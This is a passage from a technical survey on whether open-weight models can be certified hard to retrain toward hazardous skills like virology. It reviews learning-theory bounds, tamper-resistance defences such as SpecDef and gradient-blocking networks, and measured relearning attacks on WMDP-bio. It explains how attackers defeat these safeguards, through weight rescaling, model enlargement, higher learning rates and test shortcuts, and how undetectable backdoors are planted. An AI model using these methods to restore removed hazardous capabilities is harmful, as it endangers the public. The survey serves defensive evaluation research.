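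The theorem requires $k$ to be a power of two that grows in proportion to $n$. It also uses rounded weights, restricted attention and gates that activate each layer only at the positions of its level. Huang and colleagues set these gates by hand, but the settings depend only on $n$ and $k$, so they do not reveal the hidden set.

The error bound shrinks exponentially in $n^{\epsilon/16}$, so it becomes small only for very long inputs. At $n = 100$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the prescribed step gives each of the correct positions an attention score of 2, and together they receive only about 13% of the attention. In practice, the method works on much shorter inputs. A four-layer network trained on 30-bit inputs with 16 hidden positions reached 100% accuracy with no intermediate steps visible. Its loss jumped each time a level of steps was removed, then quickly fell back.

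*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) needs only one layer, with a simplified form of attention. Each intermediate step adds one hidden bit. The network's output function is fixed in advance and equals 0 at even whole numbers and 1 at odd ones. Once training has put a weight of 1 on every hidden position and 0 on the others, the network counts the 1s in the hidden positions and outputs the parity of that count.

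Training starts with a phase that includes all the steps, and each later phase removes the earliest remaining step. The network has already found the positions that the removed steps covered, so it has to find just one more. Each phase takes $T$ gradient steps, with $T$ proportional to $n$, on a batch of at least $Cn^3\log(kT/\delta)$ examples, where $C$ is an unspecified constant. For $n = 100$ bits, the $n^3$ factor alone is a million. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final network is correct on every possible input.

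| Result | How the trained network answers | Order of examples | Order of updates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Suzuki, teacher forcing | Writes the steps | $n^{2+\epsilon}$ | 1 | Order $n^{-\epsilon/8}$ |
| Kim and Suzuki, own steps | Writes the steps | $n^{2+\epsilon}$ | $\log_2 k$ | Exponentially small in $n^{\epsilon/16}$ |
| Huang and colleagues | Directly | $n^{2+\epsilon}$ per stage | $\log_2 k$ | Exponentially small in $n^{\epsilon/16}$ |
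| Tsilivis and colleagues | Directly | $n^3\log(kT/\delta)$ per phase | $kn$ | None |

All of these proofs build a two-bit or many-bit parity function into the network, which makes the search easier. Tsilivis and colleagues also ran an experiment with an ordinary ReLU network, which has no such function built in. They trained it to predict the parity of 12 hidden positions in a 25-bit input, flipped 10% of the final labels, and supplied the correct running results as extra inputs. They removed these hints one by one during training, and the network learned to predict the parity without them, while training without any hints failed. Training on a single data set that mixed examples from every stage also worked, so an attacker would not need to schedule the removal of hints.

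Internalization can make a skill less reliable. On related tasks, such as summing as many as 25 numbers modulo a fixed number, networks that had internalized the steps often failed on inputs from a different distribution than the training data, while networks that wrote out their steps lost little or no accuracy. An attacker who cares more about correct answers than about speed can let the model keep writing out its steps.

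### Accuracy with and without the steps

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, separated the effect of including intermediate steps in the training data from the effect of writing them at test time. They trained four-layer transformers on the parity of all the input bits, so the networks had no hidden subset to find. In one version, called dense supervision, the network saw only the input bits but had to predict, at every position, the parity of the bits up to that point. It wrote no steps at test time.

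| Training | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | Network writes its steps | 1.000 at every length from 8 to 256 bits |
| Written steps | Other text replaces the steps | 0.493 to 0.509 |
| Dense supervision | Direct answer | At least 0.997 in 15 of 18 runs, 0.50 in the others |
| Final answers only | Direct answer | 0.66 at 8 bits, 0.50 at greater lengths |

The networks trained on written steps depended on them completely. This dependence came from their training rather than the architecture, since most of the networks with dense supervision computed the same parities directly. Training on final answers alone failed even though the target was fixed and known, much as in Abbe and Sandon's experiment with black and white squares.

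A related task suggests that longer training would not have helped. Every reordering of five objects is either odd or even, and a sequence of reorderings has an odd result exactly when it contains an odd number of odd reorderings. He and colleagues found that networks trained only on final answers were still at chance in predicting whether the result was odd or even after 120,000 training steps. With dense supervision, 21 of 27 runs on sequences of 16 to 128 reorderings learned to predict it.

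Some tasks do require written steps at test time, such as finding the exact result of a long sequence of even permutations of five objects. Under a standard conjecture about circuits, no transformer of fixed depth can do noticeably better than guessing in a single pass once the sequence is long enough. The accuracy of four-layer networks trained with dense supervision fell sharply at 64 permutations, while networks that wrote their steps were right at every length tested, up to 128. This limit would hinder only an attacker who needed the network to answer without writing steps.

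### When correct steps do not help

Even correct steps can leave a problem hard to learn if they come from more than one source. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* studies tasks in which each step checks whether a weighted sum of recent bits reaches a threshold. An efficient algorithm can learn them from one source's steps. With two sources that always agree on the final answer but reach it differently, learning can be as hard as a lattice problem, even if every example is labeled with its source.

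The proof uses the decryption function from Klivans and Sherstov's theorem. One source computes it as an intersection of tests, as in that theorem, and the other as a union, which gives 1 if any test outputs 1. The intersection source supplies only examples labeled 1, where every test outputs 1, and the union source supplies only examples labeled 0, where every test outputs 0. The intermediate steps therefore only repeat the final label, and a learner would still have to break the encryption to do even slightly better than chance. The theorem rules this out if quantum computers cannot solve certain lattice problems even in subexponential time.

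Here the difficulty depends on the learner being unable to predict from an input which source covers it. Otherwise, the learner could train one predictor per source and choose the right one each time. A learner that can't predict the source can still run both predictors and obtain two worked solutions, at least one of which is very likely correct. That may be enough for an attacker who can check solutions.

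The paper proves a similar hardness result for sources that contribute at random and without labels, provided the number of sources grows slowly with the size of the problem. Here, filtering the data down to one source makes learning easy, because each source covers the full range of inputs. A learner that requests steps for examples of its choice also succeeds, even if the source changes from one batch to the next, as long as each batch comes from a single source. The algorithm trains a predictor on each batch and combines the predictors. The number of worked examples it needs per batch does not depend on how accurate the final predictor has to be.

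The same paper shows that noisy parities, unlike the decryption example, can become learnable when their intermediate steps are given, even if the learner cannot work out which source covers which inputs. A parity's running results reveal hidden bits whatever the final label is, whereas the decryption steps add no information beyond the label.

Learning from mixed sources thus depends on whether the steps carry information beyond the answer and whether the learner can get steps in one style for the full range of inputs. An attacker can influence both by filtering the data, requesting new solutions or rewriting old ones. Developers of ordinary models already do this kind of work. For example, NuminaMath-CoT, a public data set of mathematical solutions, combines school exercises, olympiad problems and forum posts in a uniform format.

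### What a certificate has to say about the data

A lower bound on learning depends on both the function and the form of the data. For a large parity, a certificate may be valid if the attacker's data source $P$ supplies only inputs and final answers, but false if $P$ also supplies intermediate results. The developer can restrict $P$ to inputs and final answers in the theorem, but cannot stop attackers from training on intermediate results.

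Cryptographic hardness has the same weakness. In the construction of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, the value kept after the first input bit acts as the key for all the remaining rounds. If training examples showed the value kept after each round, two examples, one whose input starts with 0 and one whose input starts with 1, would let anyone compute the function on every input. The theorem that no efficient learner can beat guessing would still be true, but it would not apply to those data.

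Writing the intermediate steps requires knowing the key, which for a parity is the hidden set. A developer can therefore prevent anyone from producing new worked examples by drawing a key at random and then destroying it. No one can protect published scientific knowledge this way, because experts can explain it step by step, though their explanations will cover more of some hazardous tasks than of others.

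## Theorems about the released weights

A developer cannot change how hard virology is to learn, but can choose the weights an attacker starts from. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and gradient descent can progress much faster from some of them than from others. Several theorems show how a developer can choose among these settings to slow or stop training without changing the model's behaviour. The difficulty lies in the starting weights rather than in the function, and an attacker who holds the weights can change them.

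### A network whose gradient is always zero

The most extreme of these theorems comes from research on a different threat. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client and hides in it a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. The client might hope to destroy the backdoor by training the network a little further.

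Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to turn any network $N$ into a network $N'$ that gives the same output on every input but has a gradient of zero for every loss. Gradient descent therefore never changes the weights of $N'$. The new network has one more layer than $N$ and about three times as many weights.

The proof uses threshold units, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. $N'$ contains three copies of $N$ that read the same input. A new output unit takes a majority vote of their answers $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ by outputting 1 if

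$$v_1 + v_2 + v_3 \ge \tfrac{3}{2}.$$

The copies always agree, so the sum is either 0 or 3. Changing a single weight in one copy can change only that copy's answer, and the other two outvote it. In the output unit, the threshold could lie anywhere between 0 and 3, or the weight on one of the answers could take any value above $-\tfrac12$, without changing the output. Every derivative of the output is therefore zero, and by the chain rule so is the gradient of any loss computed from the output. Rounding errors do not help the trainer either, because any one weight can move by almost 1.5 without affecting the output.

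This result depends largely on the threshold units. Their response is a step, so even in the original network a tiny change to a weight has no effect unless some unit is exactly at its threshold. The vote handles those borderline cases. Language models use units with sloped responses, which make it possible to train them by gradient descent.

The theorem applies only to someone who trains $N'$ as given. The proof considers changing one weight at a time, but changing the same weight in two copies can change the outcome of the vote. An attacker could also work with a single copy, attach new trainable layers, or use an update rule that does not need the exact gradient. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that such a rule can succeed on flat units where gradient descent gets little signal. None of these attacks requires solving a computationally hard problem. The theorem is enough for the case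 Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind, in which a user adjusts the network without inspecting it. The construction is a poor fit for a developer who wants people to adapt the model, because it also blocks harmless training.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) tries to be more selective by blocking the gradients from harmful examples. In one test, the model could still tell harmful examples from safe ones after further training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, but that test updated only the last five transformer layers and kept part of the defence frozen. Under harmful retraining, the safeguard can last as long as it blocks every harmful example, but it fails once some of them contribute gradients. Because the attacker chooses the examples, a guarantee would require showing that no harmful example can get through.

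### SpecDef and curvature

A developer can also leave the gradient in place but make training diverge unless the steps are tiny. Suppose the loss along one direction is $\tfrac12 L\theta^2$, where $L$ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. A step of gradient descent multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta L$, so if the learning rate $\eta$ is above $2/L$, the error grows with every step. Ordinary gradient descent uses one learning rate for all the weights, so the most sharply curved direction limits progress in all the others. With a curvature of a million in one direction and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, an error in a direction of curvature 1 takes about 690,000 steps to halve.

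In their paper on convergence-rate control, Rosati and colleagues introduced SpecDef (spectral deformation), which creates such a direction on purpose. A weight matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of selected matrices by a factor $\alpha$ and inserts an extra layer after each matrix to undo the added stretching, so the model's output stays the same. Treating ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model with 20 billion weights, takes less than 15 seconds. Even with $\alpha$ at a billion, scores on standard benchmarks changed by at most about a point.

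For example, suppose a model with two weights, $w = 1000$ and $c = 1/1000$, outputs $cwx$ for an input $x$. The weights multiply to 1, so the output equals the input, but a small change in $c$ changes the output a thousand times as much as it would if $w$ were 1. For an input of 1, the curvature of the squared loss along $c$ is $w^2$, or a million.

In a full network, the curvature is a large matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian, $H$. Rosati and colleagues proved a lower bound on its largest singular value, $\sigma_1(H)$. If some block of the Hessian is a product $ABC$ in which $B$ is a weight matrix, then

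$$\sigma_1(H) \ge q_1 q_2\, s_A s_B s_C.$$

Here $s_B$ is the largest singular value of $B$, and $s_A$ and $s_C$ can be any singular values of $A$ and $C$. In a three-layer network, for example, the block for the first and third layers contains the weight matrix of the second. Raising $s_B$ raises the bound in proportion. The factors $q_1$ and $q_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the direction that $B$ stretches most lines up with the directions that $A$ and $C$ pass on. If they line up badly, the bound can be close to zero, so the developer may have to treat more layers or more singular values.

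Many language models stop learning when the learning rate is below about $10^{-6}$, because the updates are too small to have any effect. Rosati and colleagues therefore suggest starting with an $\alpha$ of about a million, though a smaller value was often enough. The attacker then has to choose between rates that make training diverge and rates too low to have any effect. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a large enough $\alpha$ made training diverge at every rate tested, and three optimisers that take account of curvature did not get around the defence. But SpecDef slows training on all data, so it obstructs harmless fine-tuning, such as teaching the model Welsh, as much as harmful fine-tuning, such as teaching it virology.

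### What the iteration bounds count

The theory behind SpecDef uses two classical results about smooth losses. A loss is $L$-smooth if its gradient never changes by more than $L$ times the distance moved, which means that $L$ is at least $\sigma_1(H)$. Let $D$ be the distance from the released weights to a point where the gradient is zero. For gradient descent with a learning rate of $1/L$, the number of steps $k$ needed to bring the length of the gradient down to $\epsilon$ is given as

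$$k \ge \frac{L^2D^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

If the loss is also convex, or bowl-shaped, a faster method due to Nesterov brings the loss to within $\epsilon$ of its minimum with

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2LD^2}{\epsilon}} - 1.$$

If $L$ becomes a million times larger, the first figure grows by a factor of $10^{12}$ and the second by a factor of 1,000.

These are upper bounds on the number of steps needed, although Rosati and colleagues describe them as lower bounds. Their derivation starts from a guarantee that after $k$ steps the smallest gradient norm so far is at most $LD/\sqrt{k}$. Setting that limit equal to $\epsilon$ gives a number of steps that is always enough to reach a gradient norm of $\epsilon$. Training may get there much sooner, so the result doesn't guarantee a minimum number of steps.

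The two-weight model shows how large the gap can be. If an attacker wants the model to multiply by 2 instead of 1, raising $c$ from 0.001 to 0.002 is enough, so $D$ is about 0.001, while $L$ is at least a million. For a gradient of length 1, the formula gives at least a million steps. Gradient descent with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ makes the change in one step, because the slope along $c$ is $-1000$ and the first step therefore adds the required 0.001 to $c$.

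This happens because the steep direction is also the one useful to the attack. High curvature slows an attack only to the extent that the attack depends on other directions. Rosati and colleagues saw a milder form of this in practice: small values of $\alpha$ sometimes sped up training because the gradients were larger. They rely on large values, at which training diverges.

Nesterov's rate is the best possible worst-case rate for methods that use only gradients. Some smooth convex functions make every such method take about that long, but this does not show that the loss of a particular released model is one of them. Similarly, a proof that a class of functions is hard to learn does not show that a particular function in the class is hard to learn.

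*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le et al., 2026) makes a similar objection to a related group of defences, which try to increase the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. A standard theorem guarantees that each step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most $1 - 1/\kappa$. When $\kappa$ is a million, the guaranteed progress is tiny, but the actual progress may be much greater.

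They then prove true lower bounds for plain gradient descent. For ordinary learning rates, the bound on the remaining loss is the initial loss, multiplied by $(1-1/\kappa)^3$ at each step, minus a term that depends on the squared lengths of the gradients along the way. If those gradients are large, the bound falls below zero and gives no guarantee. So a large condition number protects the model only if the harmful loss is also nearly flat around the released weights. Their method, BECON, trains for both properties because an attacker could compensate for small gradients with a larger learning rate, but high curvature makes a larger rate unstable.

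The theorem has two weaknesses as a certificate. First, a developer does not know in advance what gradients an attack will encounter. Second, the theorem assumes positive curvature in every direction, an assumption that neural networks do not satisfy. For example, the two-weight model computes the same function if $w$ doubles and $c$ halves, so its loss is constant along that path. Large networks have many such paths.

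### What it costs to undo SpecDef

SpecDef's inserted layers are easy to see, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who recognises them can reverse the change. Their limit theorem also covers defences of this type that the developer hides. Let $M$ be the largest singular value among the model's weight matrices. An attacker who understands the defence can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by making the model about $k$ times larger. If $M$ is a million, tripling the model's size reduces it to 100, and making the model six times larger reduces it to 10. The developer can easily raise $M$ to $10^{12}$, but that only doubles the $k$ the attacker needs to reach the same value.

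They measured the overhead on SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million weights. Applying SpecDef to every layer had already increased the number of weights to 876 million.

| Multiplier $\alpha$ | Further growth needed to restore training |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 4 times |
| 1 million | About 6 times |
| 10 million | About 10 times |

In one of these attacks, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. In the earlier example, 10,000 steps took one data-centre chip under three hours. They would take a little under three days if the growth at the highest multiplier were the same for a model with 8 billion weights and training time grew in proportion to size.

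A companion theorem shows that a developer who preserves the model's function can raise the largest curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, and the attack applies to exactly those changes. The theorem assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices do not amplify signals or their derivatives much. Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of convergence cannot provide security against a determined attacker. They still see a use for it where there is no adversary, such as preventing people from removing safety training by accident.

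They apply this conclusion to any method that tries to maximise training time, which goes beyond their theorems about curvature. Rescaling the weights would not help an attacker who had to learn a large random parity, because averages over the data contain almost no information about the hidden set, whatever coordinates the network uses.

*Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), by some of the same researchers, aims to make the defence selective. A distribution-specific defence would slow training on chosen kinds of data and leave the rest alone, which would remove SpecDef's main practical drawback. A finite-sample guarantee holds for a stated amount of data instead of only as the amount approaches infinity, but it is not necessarily stronger against attackers. In their October 2026 paper on removing information, Rosati and colleagues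 describe this work, together with SpecDef, as a study of function-preserving changes to curvature with convergence guarantees "under specified attack assumptions", so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who breaks those assumptions. If the method raises curvature through the weight matrices, as SpecDef does, the limit theorem applies to it too.

### Why removing information is not enough

Filtering and unlearning suggest another kind of certificate, based on what the released weights no longer contain. The natural measure is mutual information, the amount one random quantity reveals about another, which is zero exactly when the two are independent. The October paper proves that mutual information alone cannot give a useful lower bound on recovery time.

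The general argument uses the kind of rescaling that sped up recovery in BERT-Tiny. This rescaling multiplies one group of weights by $\alpha$ and divides another by $\alpha$ without changing the function. Gradient descent on the rescaled model is equivalent to training the original with a learning rate $\alpha^2$ times smaller for the first group and $\alpha^2$ times larger for the second. With $\alpha = 10$, each rate changes by a factor of 100. The rescaling loses no information, so a certificate that depends only on mutual information must give the same figure for every version of the model. That figure therefore cannot exceed the recovery time of the fastest version.

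This would be harmless if even the fastest version were slow, but an example with a single weight shows that it need not be slow. The input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the correct label is $X$. The model outputs $aX$, and the developer releases it with $a = 0$. The output is then always 0, so it has zero mutual information with the label, and no method of predicting the label from the output can beat a coin toss.

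Because $X^2 = 1$, the squared loss on every example is

$$\tfrac12(aX - X)^2 = \tfrac12(a-1)^2.$$

Its slope is $a - 1$, which is $-1$ at the released weight. One step with a learning rate of 1 gives

$$a_1 = 0 - 1\cdot(-1) = 1,$$

and the model now labels every input correctly. Any certificate based only on mutual information has to allow for this case, so when the information is zero it can promise at most one step.

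The example covers filtering as well as unlearning. Rosati and colleagues add a second set of weights for a useful task and train it only on safe data. All the released weights are then independent of the harmful examples, but the attack still restores the harmful skill in one step without disturbing the useful one. Recovery is quick because the input already has the right form for the task, and removing the skill did not change that.

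A slightly larger model, with output $abX$, shows that two releases with the same information can respond very differently to gradient descent. Both $(a,b) = (0,1)$ and $(0,0)$ produce an output of 0. From $(0,1)$, one step again gives a perfect model. At $(0,0)$, both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never moves the weights. But this defense is as weak as the majority vote, since an attacker who moves either weight slightly away from zero can train normally.

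Conversely, a model can keep all the information and recover no faster. Suppose the developer trains the weight $a$ on one harmful example, labeled $+1$ or $-1$, and then on 100 safe examples labeled 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, $a$ ends up at about $+0.0000027$ or $-0.0000027$, and its sign still reveals the harmful label with certainty. Yet bringing the loss down to 0.01 at the same learning rate takes 19 steps, the same number as for a model never trained on the harmful example.

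Filtering or unlearning may still slow an attack by raising the initial loss or changing how the weights respond to training. Rosati and colleagues also prove that recovery is fast when the model's outputs remain sensitive enough to the weights in the directions that reduce the harmful loss. This result gives a number of training steps that is enough for the attacker to succeed. A certificate would instead need to limit how much progress any permitted attack can make at every point along its path. Rosati and colleagues point out that a measurement taken at release does not provide this limit if the model's features change during training.

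### How these proofs compare with hardness of learning

The theorems about released weights describe particular ways of training. Proofs based on pseudorandom functions limit everything an efficient attacker could do.

| Result | What it proves | Attackers it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, persistence | Training never changes the weights | Gradient descent on the rewritten threshold network |
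| Rosati and colleagues, SpecDef | A number of steps that is enough, which rises with curvature | Gradient descent at rate $1/L$, or Nesterov's method on a convex loss |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A minimum remaining loss, given the gradients along the way | Plain gradient descent with positive curvature in every direction |
| Hardness of pseudorandom functions | No noticeable advantage over guessing | Every efficient algorithm, if the functions are secure |

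The first three results need no cryptographic assumption, but they also do not require the attacker to solve a hard problem. They count the steps a particular optimiser takes, and an attacker can often reduce that number by rescaling the weights or enlarging the model. These changes do not help if the target depends on a random key that was not used to make the weights.

A cryptographic proof can hold even when the weights are public. The main backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The weights contain only the public key that checks signatures. Without the secret key, someone who has the complete network cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original, because that would mean forging a signature. Ordinary training does not disturb the check either, since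 every ordinary input fails it and its weights receive no gradient. But the proof protects only the secret inputs, so someone who finds the circuit that performs the check can remove it.

None of the theorems about released weights gives a comparable reduction for relearning. The hard problem in the signature proof depends on a key that the developer withholds from the release, and public knowledge such as virology has no such key.

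## Measured relearning of hazardous capabilities

No theorem so far gives a lower bound on the computation needed to relearn virology, but several groups have measured how quickly models regain removed biology knowledge. In most published attacks, models regain their scores within a few hundred training steps, and often within a few dozen. If this knowledge were hard to learn in the way a large parity is, an attacker would see a long plateau, and the computation needed would rise steeply with the difficulty of the task. Models never trained on the relevant texts take longer to learn the material in some tests, but how much longer depends heavily on the attack.

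### The WMDP-bio test

Most of these experiments use WMDP-bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Subject experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself, on topics such as virology, viral vectors and the history of bioweapons. The test measures recall of facts, so a high score does not show that a model could help anyone carry out laboratory work.

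A model's score can also rise without the model learning any new biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly when shown only the options. The paper therefore reports results on the other 868 questions, and in a format where the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options. Training on deliberately false biology often raised the scores of models that had never seen the real material. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false texts made the models better at exploiting cues in the test.

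These shortcuts matter because the largest comparison of defences counts an attack as successful if the model reaches 60% accuracy on the ordinary test. A model that got all 405 shortcut questions right would need only 41% on the other questions to reach that level. Before any attack, a model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on unfiltered data scored 43% on those other questions, and one trained on strongly filtered data scored 35%. If they learned the shortcuts perfectly and nothing else, the first model would reach 61% and the second about 55%.

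### Steps to 60% accuracy

In the February 2026 paper that introduced SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues trained each model on 1,020 WMDP-bio questions and tested it on 255 others. They used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the update to each weight, with six questions per step. A run ended when accuracy passed 60%, when the model's ability to predict ordinary text collapsed, or after 510 steps (three passes through the training questions).

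The table gives the average number of steps over three runs with different random seeds. ELM, RMU and GradDiff are unlearning methods. TAR, a defence by Tamirisa and colleagues, trains a model against simulated attacks.

| Model | Accuracy at release | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | Rate $10^{-5}$ | Rate $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untouched | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
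| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | Not reached | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| GradDiff | 23% | Not reached | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Trained on filtered data | 41% | No result | No result | Not reached | 126 |

At the highest learning rate, the ELM model needed only 20 steps, or 120 questions. The untouched Llama model went from 48% to 61% after 60 questions. Sixty examples cannot teach the facts behind 255 different questions, so most of that gain probably came from learning how to take the test. The unlearned models must also have recovered knowledge that was still in their weights, since some started below random guessing.

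*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar result for other unlearned models. A few texts from the removed material fully restored the lost knowledge, as did a few related texts that the developer had meant the model to keep. Unrelated Wikipedia text did not. An attacker may therefore not need any hazardous text to undo this kind of unlearning.

TAR comes closest to showing a plateau. At the lowest learning rate, its accuracy rose only from 29% to 31% in 510 steps, which would look much like a network failing to learn a parity. But at five times that rate, the model passed 60% in 126 steps. At the three middle rates that Rosati and colleagues tested, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate stays between $6.1 \times 10^{-4}$ and $6.6 \times 10^{-4}$. This is what one would expect if training had to move the weights a fixed distance, because the size of AdamW's steps is roughly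 proportional to the learning rate. After adjusting for the learning-rate schedule, the attack at the lowest rate covered a little more than half of that distance. TAR delays the first visible progress, but a higher learning rate shortens the delay, whereas a parity on many bits remains infeasible to learn at any learning rate.

An evaluator who tries only low learning rates can thus mistake a slow attack for a strong defence. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same pattern on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about fictitious authors, where recovery was negligible at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ but not at higher rates. Newer unlearning methods reduce recovery under a given attack. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports this for an extra training stage tested on WMDP, although recovery still increased with the share of removed material in the attacker's data.

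Three seeds is also a small sample. GradDiff's average of 223 steps has a standard deviation of 248, which is consistent with two runs of about 80 steps and one that reached the 510-step limit.

The rows of the table do not all use the same base model. Rosati and colleagues describe the base model for the unlearning methods as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one place and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in another. O'Brien and colleagues trained the model with filtered data from scratch, so it is not a Llama model. Even its unfiltered counterpart does not learn effectively at learning rates below $10^{-5}$. The filtered model's 126 steps at the highest rate, compared with 10 for Llama, could therefore reflect a weaker model as well as missing knowledge. Isolating the effect of filtering requires comparing the filtered model with its unfiltered counterpart.

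### Removing the knowledge before training

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion weights on different data, using 550 billion tokens for each. For the strong filter, they compiled a list of 6,178 terms, mostly from virology and neighbouring fields, and dropped every document that contained at least two of them. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in a final phase with more scientific text. A weaker filter used a classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless, so it removed only about 5% of the documents in that phase.

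On the 868 questions without known shortcuts, accuracy fell from 43% for the unfiltered model to 35% with the strong filter and 34% with the weak one. Scores on general tests hardly changed. The filtered models contained almost no knowledge of the subject, although the unfiltered model did not contain much either.

The attack consisted of two passes through 24,453 documents on the removed topics, or 305 million tokens, in roughly 10,000 steps at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Two runs trained all the weights and two trained only small added matrices. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout the attack, holding out more than ten times as long as the defences applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the post-training defences.

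The attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or 34 chip-hours, which is around 0.2% of the roughly 15,600 chip-hours used to train one of the models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would take little extra compute and suggest that good training data may be the real bottleneck. Making the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than \$200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. It is unknown how much of that material an attacker would need.

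The same filtered model withstood 10,000 training steps in one study but scored above 60% after 126 steps in the other because the studies used different training data and tests. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on scientific documents and removed the shortcut questions from the test, while Rosati and colleagues trained it on questions in the test's format and kept the shortcut questions. The quick recovery may therefore reflect a good deal of test-taking skill and less knowledge of biology than the score suggests.

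The result also depends on how many examples the attacker uses per step. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the filtered model still scored 48% after 510 steps of six questions. When Rosati and colleagues used batches of 16 and combined the gradients from ten batches, it passed 60% in about 200 steps. If each of those steps was a full update on 160 questions, this attack processed about ten times as many examples as the failed one, counting repeats. A certificate stated in steps would therefore have to specify the batch size.

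Filtered models can also still use information supplied in the prompt, and they did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. An attacker who already has the documents for a relearning attack could therefore paste them into the prompt instead. Combining the filter with a defence applied after training stopped the model from using such passages, but O'Brien and colleagues found that no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with passages.

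### Rescaling the filtered model

In their October 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues tested whether the filtered model's resistance came from its missing knowledge or from the particular weights that represent the model. They used the rescaling that had sped up recovery in BERT-Tiny, this time multiplying the query weights in every attention layer by $\alpha$ and dividing the key weights by $\alpha$. The change takes one pass over those weights and needs no data or training.

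They then trained all the weights on 1,173 WMDP-bio questions with plain stochastic gradient descent, four questions at a time, for 293 steps. They kept 100 questions for testing and measured accuracy every 25 steps. The table shows means and standard deviations over three runs, except for the number of steps, which is a median.

| Model | $\alpha$ | Steps to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-out questions |
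|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9 ± 1.8% | 60.0 ± 2.2% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5 ± 7.6% | 42.7 ± 5.4% |
| Strong filter | 1 | 150 | 58.5 ± 5.0% | 45.3 ± 4.1% |
| Strong filter | 8 | 125 | 69.3 ± 4.4% | 54.0 ± 5.0% |

With both models as released, filtering seemed to help, since the filtered model ended almost 15 points lower on held-out questions. But when rescaled with $\alpha = 8$, the filtered model learned the training questions as quickly and as well as the unfiltered model. Rescaling the unfiltered model by $1/24$ made it learn more slowly than the filtered model as released, even though it had been trained on all the documents the filter removed. Under this attack, the choice of scale therefore mattered at least as much as the filter.

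Rosati and colleagues call the tamper resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* an artefact of parameterisation, but their data do not fully support this. On held-out questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one. That gap is uncertain because, with 100 questions, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about five points. Repeating the runs does not reduce this error, since all three used the same questions and the seeds changed only the order of the training examples.

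The comparison also uses a scale that speeds up relearning for the filtered model but keeps the unfiltered model at its original scale. An attacker could rescale either model, so measuring what filtering adds would require the fastest scale for each, and the paper reports no faster scale for the unfiltered model. It also does not repeat the 10,000-step attack on scientific documents. Its analysis of why rescaling helps applies to plain gradient descent, not to optimisers such as AdamW.

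The test is still a problem for anyone seeking a certificate, because the advantage measured at the released scale shrank or vanished after a preparation that takes very few resources. A developer therefore could not guarantee that advantage. This result agrees with the same paper's theorem that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow recovery.

### Students that start from random weights

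Filtering requires a developer to decide what to remove before training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that had already been trained could become as resistant to relearning as a filtered one. They trained a small language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second, the oracle, on the English alone. In a parallel experiment on arithmetic, the skills to remove were multiplication and division.

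They then used distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to reproduce another's outputs. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and another from random weights. Both learned to match the oracle almost perfectly on Korean and English text, so their outputs gave little sign that one had started from the bilingual model.

Next, Lee and colleagues trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and recorded the best result for the attacker. The student that started from the bilingual weights relearned Korean quickly. The student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle, which had never been taught Korean. The arithmetic experiment gave the same result. Since the students behaved alike before the attack, the difference must have come from what the first student retained from the bilingual weights.

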